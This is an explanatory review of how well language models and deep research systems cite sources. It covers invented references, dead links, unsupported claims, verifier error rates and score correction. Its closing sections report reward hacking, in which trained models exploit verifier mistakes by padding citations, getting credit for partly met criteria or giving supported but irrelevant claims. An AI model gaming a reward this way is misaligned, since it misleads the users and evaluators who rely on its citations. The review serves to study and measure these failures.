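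Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked by hand a sample of CiteVerifier's verdicts on the models' references. All 400 accepted references in the sample were valid, and 392 of the 400 rejected ones were invalid. They then ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. It flagged 2,530, which 16 research assistants reviewed over about a month. Only 739 of these (29%) were invalid. Most of the others were real papers that took a long manual search to find.

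When the same program flagged a reference as invalid, it was right 98% of the time for references written by models and 29% of the time for references in published papers. The difference is mainly because half of the models' references were invalid, compared with about one in 3,000 of the published ones. The program wrongly flagged 1,791 published references, which is less than 0.1% of them but more than the number that were actually invalid.

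An untraceable reference doesn't prove that an author used a language model, either. A 2022 USENIX Security paper, published before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of a 2021 conference, but the researchers checked that conference's proceedings and found no such paper. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Wider use of language models is the most likely reason for the rise, but not for all of the 1.61%.

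### CiteAudit's stricter rule

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, test programs that detect fake references. Their definition of a real reference covers five fields: title, authors, identifier, venue and year. If each field k scores 1 when it is consistent with the published record and 0 when it isn't, the reference gets the product

S = ∏ₖ 1(field k is consistent)

One wrong field makes the product zero, so a citation to a real paper counts as "fake" if it omits an author. But the rule tolerates abbreviations and small differences in year between a preprint and its published version.

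The benchmark has two sets. For the first, the researchers planted errors in 2,500 genuine references and left 3,586 others unchanged. The second contains 467 naturally occurring fakes and 2,889 real references, mostly from manuscripts and preprints. The table shows how often each system wrongly flagged a real reference, followed by how often it caught a fake one.

| System | Real ones flagged, planted set | Real ones flagged, natural set | Fakes caught, planted set | Fakes caught, natural set |
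|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 99% | 75% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 72% | 72% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 4% | 5% | 97% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 went from no false alarms to flagging almost half of the real references in the natural set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms fell sharply. Shi and colleagues still write that the two sets give consistent results. Their statistical test of consistency covers only the fakes that GPTZero caught, not the real references, where GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled. Messier formatting in the natural set might explain the results for GPT-5.2 and GPTZero, but not the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

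CiteAudit's own system is much steadier, although its published instructions don't fully explain its score. The system missed only 72 of the 2,500 fakes, which include references with invented identifiers or deleted authors. Yet the prompt for the final judgment omits the paper's identifier and tells the model to accept shortened author lists. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the system would also wrongly flag about two references in a perfect bibliography of 39, the average length for papers in GhostCite.

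CiteAudit doesn't test whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it, although its subtitle is "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?" A citation of CiteAudit itself shows why that matters. *Cited but Not Verified* credits CiteAudit with the finding that commercial models invent 11% to 57% of citations. CiteAudit's current version doesn't include that range, though an earlier version may have. The range matches the one in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. The citation therefore points to a real paper on the right topic, but the paper's current version doesn't support the claim.

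### Links that don't open

Chatbots with web search usually cite links instead of bibliographic references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. A program requested each address and, if it got an error, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Failed addresses with an archived copy counted as stale, since the page must once have existed, and those without one counted as hallucinated.

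| System | Links | Did not open | No archived copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten systems, which date from 2024 and 2025, 5% to 18% of links did not open and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. A second test covered 168,021 links from three models that were slightly newer on average. In that test, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro did not open, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

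Rao and colleagues call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because they count a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine has no copy of it. This includes real pages that disappeared without ever being archived, as they acknowledge in a footnote. However, they don't count invented addresses that happen to open. For four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o search preview, none of the roughly 110 dead links had an archived copy. The models may have invented them all, as the researchers conclude, but a real address with an extra tracking code at the end could also be missing from the archive.

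The study also reports that deep research systems hallucinate a larger share of their links than simpler search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. This result mostly reflects Gemini, which supplied 73% of the links from the two deep research systems tested. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the simpler models' average.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues let models check their own links before answering, the share that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with any page that opens. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles, which would also pass the check if they opened.

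### Three checks on each citation

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers published *Cited but Not Verified*, which tests links, relevance and support on the same citations. Fourteen models searched the web and wrote reports with links in the text. A program then split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with its links. This step follows fixed rules and needs no language model. Another program downloaded the cited pages, and each pair of sentence and page went through three checks, scored 1 or 0:

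- Does the link lead to accessible content?
- Is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A language model judges this.
- Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence? A language model judges this too. The score is 0 if the page contradicts them or doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain.

The table gives the results for seven of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

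| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Claim supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all eleven models, at least 94% of citations had working links and at least 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Link and relevance scores were also poor predictors of support. GPT-5.4 had the best link score and the second-best relevance score, but more than half of its citations did not support the claim. A reader who finds that a cited page is on the right topic has therefore learned very little about whether the claim is accurate.

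Three open models did worse, mainly because they often failed to produce a report with citations. No published run of these checks appears to cover models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why the support scores may be too low

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures support. A true sentence with the wrong link scores 0, and so does one the judge is unsure about. The scores therefore don't mean that 23% to 61% of the sentences were false.

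Some supported sentences probably failed too. For the relevance check, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. The description of the support check mentions no limit, but the published algorithm passes the same page text to both checks, so it's unclear whether the limit applied to both. If it did, it could explain much of the gap between relevance and support. The opening of the article on pelorin, the invented migraine drug, would be enough to show that the article is about migraine treatment, but the number of migraine days might appear thousands of words later.

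The pairing rule can also create failures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a chatbot writes: "Migraine is a common condition. Several new drugs have reached the market. In a trial of 412 adults, pelorin halved the number of migraine days [1]." The program pairs the citation with all three sentences. If the article supports only the last one, the score is one out of three, although many readers would take the citation to cover only that sentence. Other readers would apply it to the whole passage, and models sometimes write that way, so neither rule is always right.

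This method can score sentences with several links too low because it judges each page separately, whereas AttributionBench joins the passages behind a claim. In the earlier example of the coup in Kinshasa, neither document alone supports the whole answer, so a sentence that correctly cites both would score zero out of two.

The judge's accuracy is also unclear. The researchers calibrated the support check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report how often they agreed with them, and they don't name the model in their description of the setup.

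The sample also seems smaller than the 130 questions the researchers report. The shares of questions for which the models produced a valid report, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 96.7%, are all multiples of one thirtieth, and several don't match any whole number out of 130. Thirty questions per model would fit every figure. In that case, the scores for Pixtral Large, which produced a valid report 16.7% of the time, come from five reports.

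The gap between relevance and support remains despite these caveats. All the models went through the same procedure, so the method alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. But the method could penalise some writing styles more than others, such as long paragraphs with one link at the end.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls (searches and other actions) two of the models could make before writing. The table shows the share of supported claims.

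| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop in support to information overload, meaning that a model matches facts to their source pages less reliably after reading more pages. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

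The samples look very small. For Claude Opus 4.6 with 50 calls, the percentages match 48 relevant pages and 30 supported claims out of 49 pairs. With 70 calls, they match 46 relevant pages and 29 supported claims out of 47 pairs. The 80.0% at two calls could be as few as four out of five, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. Larger samples with the same proportions would also fit. But if there were only 49 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, and larger if many pairs come from the same report. Still, Claude's scores fall almost steadily from row to row, which would be surprising if the differences were due to chance alone.

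GPT-5.4 also scored lower in the smaller experiment than in the main test. In the main test, where the eleven leading models typically made between 73 and 211 tool calls, 47.7% of GPT-5.4's claims were supported. In the smaller experiment, with a limit of 70 to 150 calls, only 17% to 37% were supported. The model and the checks were the same, so the choice of questions may matter about as much as the amount of searching.

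Even a real decline in the percentage wouldn't show that the extra searching did harm. After two calls, a model has little to report and can stay close to a page it just read. With more calls, it can write a longer report with more specific claims. If the smallest matching samples are right, GPT-5.4 went from 11 supported claims out of 14 at two calls to 45 out of 98 at ten. The second report has a lower share of supported claims but about four times as many of them. More searching may also lead a model to put several links on one sentence, which lowers the score when no single page supports the whole sentence. Asking for reports of the same length at every search limit would be a better test of information overload.

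### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues introduced SourceCheckup in a 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, and published their medical results in *Nature Communications* as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). The system uses language models to write medical questions, split the answers into statements and judge whether the cited sources support each statement. Doctors independently assessed some of the results.

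Between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. The 50% to 90% range looks much worse than the 30% because it is a share of answers, and one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer, as under RefChecker's strict rule.

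The two figures for GPT-4o also show that its unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest.

The rates for GPT-4o (30% of statements unsupported) and GPT-5.4 (52% of pairs unsupported) come from different tests, so they don't show that citations got worse. SourceCheckup asks medical questions, while the later study asks for long research reports and has its own rules for pairing sentences with links. Results for long reports also vary widely. *AI-generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*, a news article about a test called DeepTRACE, reports that 97.5% of one deep research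 system's statements were unsupported. The rates for ordinary search modes in that test ranged from about a quarter to nearly a half.

### Right answer, wrong passage

A model can also cite the wrong part of a document that the user supplied. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs, which were given as page images and averaged 40.6 pages. With each answer, a model had to give the page and the coordinates of a box around its evidence.

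An automatic process wrote the questions. It then identified the evidence for each one by hiding one paragraph, table or image in the document at a time and checking whether a model could still answer. The researchers discarded a question if the model could answer it no matter which part was hidden. This removed many questions about facts that appear in more than one place, for which several citations would be equally good.

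The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, gives credit for a question when

answer ≥ 4 and (relevance ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A language model rates the answer and the relevance of the cited evidence from 0 to 5, but the table gives answer ratings on a scale of 0 to 100. Recall is the share of crucial parts that the model's boxes cover closely enough.

| Model | Average answer rating | Recall | Strict Attributed Accuracy |
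|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |

Three of these models give almost equally good answers, but their combined answer and citation scores range from 17.5 to 76.0. Scoring only the answers would hide nearly all of this difference.

According to the abstract, the score requires a correct answer and a correct region, but a citation can earn credit without covering the crucial evidence if the judge rates it relevant. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31.0, so it can have reached a recall of 0.6 on at most 52% of questions (31 ÷ 0.6), and at least 7 of its 59 points must have come from the judge's relevance rating alone. This flexibility makes sense because a passage outside the crucial evidence can still support the answer. But the judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was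 also one of the models tested, and it ranked first among the open models by only 2.3 points.

Some of the failures may come from misplacing boxes rather than choosing the wrong evidence. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but the regions it cited were blank or incomplete. Ma and colleagues attribute only 1% to 5% of failures to imprecise boxes, compared with 35% to 52% for citations to the wrong page or the wrong part of a page. But a box drawn on a blank area could easily be counted as citing the wrong part of a page, even if the model had read the right paragraph.

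It is tempting to subtract 59.0 from 87.1 and conclude that GPT-5.4 miscited 28% of the questions it answered correctly. But 87.1 is an average rating, not a percentage of correct answers. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a July follow-up that uses the single-document questions from CiteVQA, has a more direct measure, the share of correct answers without appropriate evidence:

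1 − (Strict Attributed Accuracy ÷ share of correct answers)

The published averages give only ranges. If ratings are whole numbers, an average of 87.1 means that between 68% and 100% of GPT-5.4's answers were correct, so it failed to cite appropriate evidence for between 13% and 41% of them. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the same calculation gives between 73% and 83%.

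## How a verifier's errors change the score of the system it judges

A score such as GPT-5.4's 47.7% for supported claims summarises many verdicts by a verifier. The score depends on both the formula that combines the verdicts and the verifier's mistakes, and either can change which system looks best.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two usual measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Human annotators applied both to four AI search engines and found an average recall of 51.5% and an average precision of 74.5%. (AttributionBench later reused their ratings as its Stanford-GenSearch data.)

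Suppose a chatbot writes three sentences about pelorin, the invented migraine drug:

1. "In a trial of 412 adults, pelorin halved the number of migraine days [1][2]." The trial report and a review article each support the whole sentence.
2. "It starts to work within an hour [1]." The trial report has nothing on this.
3. "Migraine is more common in women than in men." There is no citation.

Citations fully support one of the three sentences, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations support their sentence, so precision is 67%. Citation F1, the harmonic mean, is 0.44. The third sentence is true and well known, but it still lowers recall because Liu and colleagues expect a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic".

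A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Both documents in the earlier example of the coup in Kinshasa would therefore count.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures for a benchmark called ALCE. An entailment model φ returns 1 if a text entails a statement and 0 if not. For a statement s with a set of citations C, recall is 1 when

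φ(all passages in C, s) = 1

A citation c is irrelevant when it fails to support s alone and the others manage without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation counts toward precision if the statement has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that this rule marks a reasonable citation as redundant when it supports half of a sentence and another citation supports the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues' rule has the same effect, although readers may welcome a second source.

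### Citing more or claiming less

If the chatbot deletes its second and third sentences, both scores rise to 100%. As with RefChecker's hallucination rate, there is no penalty for leaving out a true claim.

The chatbot could also attach five search results to the third sentence. If only one supports the sentence, recall doubles to 67% and precision falls to 38%, or three citations out of eight. F1 rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.48, although four of the five new links are useless. Liu and colleagues mention the extreme case of citing every page on the internet for every statement, which would give high recall and very low precision.

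Sets of citations with nearly equal F1 scores can also differ in recall and precision. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared two sets of citations for the same answers by Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's own citations had a recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1, while those from a small specialised model had a recall of 54.8 and a precision of 65.9. The F1 scores were 59.7 and 59.8, but a reader who wants every statement sourced should prefer Llama's citations, and a reader who wants to avoid useless links should prefer the small model's.

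Copying a source is the easiest way to get a high citation score. Gao and colleagues presented the top search result as the answer, cited it as the source, and got almost perfect citation scores. ALCE penalises this only through its other measures. A whole passage is unnaturally long for an answer, which lowers its fluency score, and the first two sentences of a passage usually leave out too much of the correct answer.

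Liu and colleagues suspect that the search engines of 2023 did something similar. Citation precision had a correlation of −0.96 with how useful people found the answers, perhaps because copied text is well supported but often doesn't address the question. The correlation probably uses the averages of the four search engines, so it may rest on only four data points.

### Base rates

The calculations above assume that every verdict is correct. ALCE's entailment model matched human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments, and even errors at those rates can badly distort a score.

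Suppose that a verifier is right about 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones, and that it judges a system whose claims are 90% supported. Out of 1,000 claims:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier flags | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supported | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The system scores 74% instead of 90%. Only 80 of the 260 flagged claims (31%) are unsupported, and the rest are false alarms. On a test with balanced labels, such as AttributionBench, 80% of the same verifier's flags would be correct.

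The errors also make systems look more alike. A second system with 80% supported claims would score 68%, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. A poor system with 20% supported claims would score 32%, so this verifier overrates bad systems as well as underrating good ones.

### Correcting the score

If the verifier's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. The accepted claims are a mixture of correctly accepted supported claims and wrongly accepted unsupported ones:

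reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with the true rate gives

reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for language models that act as judges.

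Researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about ±12 points around the 90%, no matter how many more claims the verifier judges. If people labelled 200 of the system's own claims and ignored the verifier, the margin would be about ±4 points. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on comparisons of chatbot answers, none of the corrected scores did better than an equal number of human labels used directly.

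The correction saves work only if the same labels can serve for many systems, or if the verifier is very accurate. It fails for a verifier that guesses, because sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, a small error in either estimate causes a large error in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes another failure, a judge that caught only about a fifth of known defects and, in one test, flagged nothing. A score of zero defects from such a judge is almost no evidence of how many there were.

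### When error rates differ between systems

Reusing labels from one system to correct another's score is safe only if the verifier has the same error rates on both. Suppose 90% of system A's claims are supported, and the verifier accepts 80% of its supported claims and rejects 80% of its unsupported ones. System B is better, with 95% of its claims supported, but it paraphrases its sources more freely, so the verifier accepts only 70% of its supported claims while still rejecting 80% of the unsupported ones. The raw scores are 74% for A and 67.5% for B, so they already rank the systems in the wrong order. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 90% for A and 79% for B, which widens the gap from 6.5 points to about 11.

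*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind with exam questions. It measures judges by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is the denominator of the correction. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In the study's most severe case, using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system before comparing them, which removes much of the saving.

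ALCE's own figures suggest that error rates vary for citations too. If the entailment model had been right 85.1% of the time on both classes for every system, it should have overrated the worst answers and underrated the best. For Vicuna-13B's answers on ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, human annotators found a recall of 13.4%. The formula predicts an automatic score of about 24%, but the actual score was 13.6%. For ChatGPT on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the human figure was 74.7%, the prediction is 67% and the actual score was 75.3%. The close match between human and automatic scores supports ALCE's averages, but it is hard to explain unless the model's false positives and false negatives cancelled out in each case, which requires its error rates to differ between cases. Applying the same correction to all the scores would have made them less accurate.

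Few studies can rule out that a verifier's error rates differ between the groups it judges, but they can disclose that they assume the rates are the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a classifier's results with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on pairs of comments in which at least one came from an AI reviewer. It applied the same rates to pairs of comments from human reviewers, and called this "a plausible but untested assumption".

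### Eight judges on one report

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured such errors for citations in long reports. Some of them also worked on *Cited but Not Verified*. They started with an AI-written report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of the cited claims. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim.

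The report yielded 624 pairs of claim and source, each with one label for relevance and one for support. Six language models proposed the 1,248 labels, and a human reviewer checked them all. The reviewer confirmed the 870 labels on which the models were unanimous and decided the other 378, of which 263 concerned relevance. Of the pairs, 79.3% passed on relevance and 18.4% on support. Since about 40% of the claims had no planted error, many of the original citations must also have failed on support.

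Eight language models then judged every pair. F1 here is for the label "pass" alone. The formula for Cohen's kappa takes chance agreement from how often the judge and the gold labels each assign a pass:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The top row of the table is a calculation for a program that passes everything.

| Judge | Relevance F1 | Relevance κ | Support F1 (95% interval) | Support κ |
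|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes everything | 0.885 | 0 | 0.311 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.64 | 0.710 (0.64–0.78) | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.54 | 0.671 (0.60–0.73) | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.55 | 0.750 (0.68–0.82) | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.52 | 0.649 (0.56–0.72) | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.46 | 0.724 (0.66–0.78) | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.46 | 0.670 (0.59–0.75) | 0.62 |
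| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.34 | 0.708 (0.64–0.77) | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.32 | 0.726 (0.65–0.79) | 0.68 |

On relevance, GPT-5-mini has an F1 of 0.908, only slightly above the 0.885 that a program would score by passing every pair. Six of the eight judges score below 0.885. The program's kappa is zero, because it agrees with the labels exactly as often as chance predicts. The judges do have some skill, but F1 is a poor measure of it when most pairs in the test pass.

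On support, the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, though those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B barely do. Leung and colleagues conclude that no judge is distinguishable from the rest, which goes a little too far. All eight judged the same pairs, so comparing their verdicts directly could detect differences that separate intervals miss.

The two leaders, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support, were also among the six models that proposed the gold labels. Leung and colleagues say the 378 disputed labels allow an independent comparison because a person decided them. On those labels, GPT-5-mini still leads on relevance with 0.832, but Claude Opus 4.6 drops to 0.672 on support, where GPT-5.4-mini leads with 0.780. Helping to propose the labels may therefore explain some of Opus's overall lead on support. All the pairs also come from a single report, which limits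 what any of these rankings can show.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the supported claims and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. These rates and the F1 scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. If 18% of the pairs in a report have support, GPT-5.4-mini would give the report a score of about 26% and GPT-OSS-120B about 12%.

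The gap would be much larger for an ordinary report. If 90% of the claims were supported and the judges kept the same error rates, GPT-5.4-mini would give the report a score of about 75% and GPT-OSS-120B would give it about 48%. The low support rates that Onweller and colleagues found for deep research systems could be partly due to a strict judge.

All eight judges were too strict on relevance, passing between 43% and 72% of pairs instead of 79%. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it asks whether the page provides "supporting information", which blurs relevance with support. On support, most of the judges erred mainly by rejecting good citations, which Leung and colleagues describe as the main error. But three judges passed more pairs than were supported according to the gold labels, so they must have accepted more bad citations than they rejected good ones. For GPT-5.4-mini,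 the figures imply about 71 wrong acceptances and 21 wrong rejections.

### When the verifier sets the reward

A biased verifier does more damage when developers train a model on its verdicts. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train AttriCite, makes higher-scoring answers more common. If the verifier accepts an unsupported citation, the model gets the same reward as it would for a supported one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this argument for invented references, which look as convincing as real ones to any evaluator that doesn't look them up. "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without improving at what it was supposed to measure.

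Some training rewards already include citation scores. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a deep research model partly on citation recall and precision, with a language model as the judge. A claim scores 1 for full support and 0.5 for partial support. An uncited claim also scores 1 if the judge classifies it as needing no citation. The judge's prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) defines full support as support for "most information in the statement", so a sentence with one invented detail could get full marks.

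Even using a verifier only to pick among finished answers inflates the score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, recall rose by 8.6 points when measured by the entailment model but by only 4.6 when judged by people, so nearly half of the apparent gain was not real. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points.

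A model can learn to exploit a verifier's errors during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared the verifier's judgments with those of a panel of three stronger models that played no part in training. Before training, the weaker of two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly passed about 10% of the medical criteria, according to the panel. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied during training, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%.

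With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest support F1 in the benchmark of Leung and colleagues, but it accepted very few bad citations. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a strict verifier may be safer to train against than its F1 implies. However, a model trained against one gets no reward for many of its good citations, so it learns more slowly and may become too cautious.

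The model exploited verifier mistakes that also occur in citation checking. In 36% of cases, the verifier passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, much as older verifiers accepted partly supported claims in CAQA. In another 21%, it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic.

### Experiments with a known true score

The panel could be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a task whose correct answer a program can compute. A model explained why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, and cited features of the situation that led to the decision, rather than documents. The program could determine exactly which features were relevant.

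One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to explain the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. After training, the model's average score from this verifier was 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation, the model cited eight features when three were enough. This is the same trick as attaching five links to one sentence, and the model learned it without anyone suggesting it. Another verifier measured recall and ignored precision. After training with it, the verifier score was 0.974 and the true score was 0.692. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871, so the task was learnable.

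One flawed verifier, a language model judge, worked about as well as the exact score in this experiment, apparently because its mistakes rarely ranked a worse explanation above a better one. The experiments used small models and one or two runs for most verifiers. The direction of the damage from other flawed verifiers replicated across setups, but its size did not.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a legal model for the number of citations, legal jargon and length, without checking whether the citations supported its claims. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%. Most of that drop occurred because the answers grew so long that a length limit cut off the final line, which contained the verdict. The rise in citations is still worrying, because every case name the researchers extracted looked properly formatted,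 but the cases may not exist.

### Accurate verdicts can still mislead

A reward can go wrong even if the verifier makes no mistakes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for the share of its claims that web searches supported. In an early experiment, the model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

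| Reward | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Share of supported claims | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus a bonus for more supported claims | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Share of supported claims, plus relevance | 68.1% | 54.4% |

Adding a term for relevance lowered support by less than two points and made the answers better than the original model's. But Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained this method and four others in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and still found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies this method produced. They used a tenth of the original training steps, so this is not a full test of the method. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers.

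Rewarding citations during training can help. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) combined a reward for correct answers with one for finding and citing each step of the evidence, and its search agents beat those trained on correct answers alone. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) found no detectable improvement in citations when training rewarded only the answer.

### Noticing the problem during training

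Developers can't detect reward hacking from the reward itself, because the reward rises whether or not the model's outputs become more correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows this with constructed cases where identical training records are compatible with different trends in correctness.

Developers who train a model against a verifier also can't measure the verifier's error rates once and then rely on the correction formula. Training moves the model towards answers that the verifier gets wrong. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robotics, points out that a correction is therefore no longer valid after the next round of training. The survey recommends also scoring the outputs with verifiers that were not used in training. This would have exposed the problem with GPT-4o-mini, which kept giving higher scores after the reference panel's scores had levelled off.

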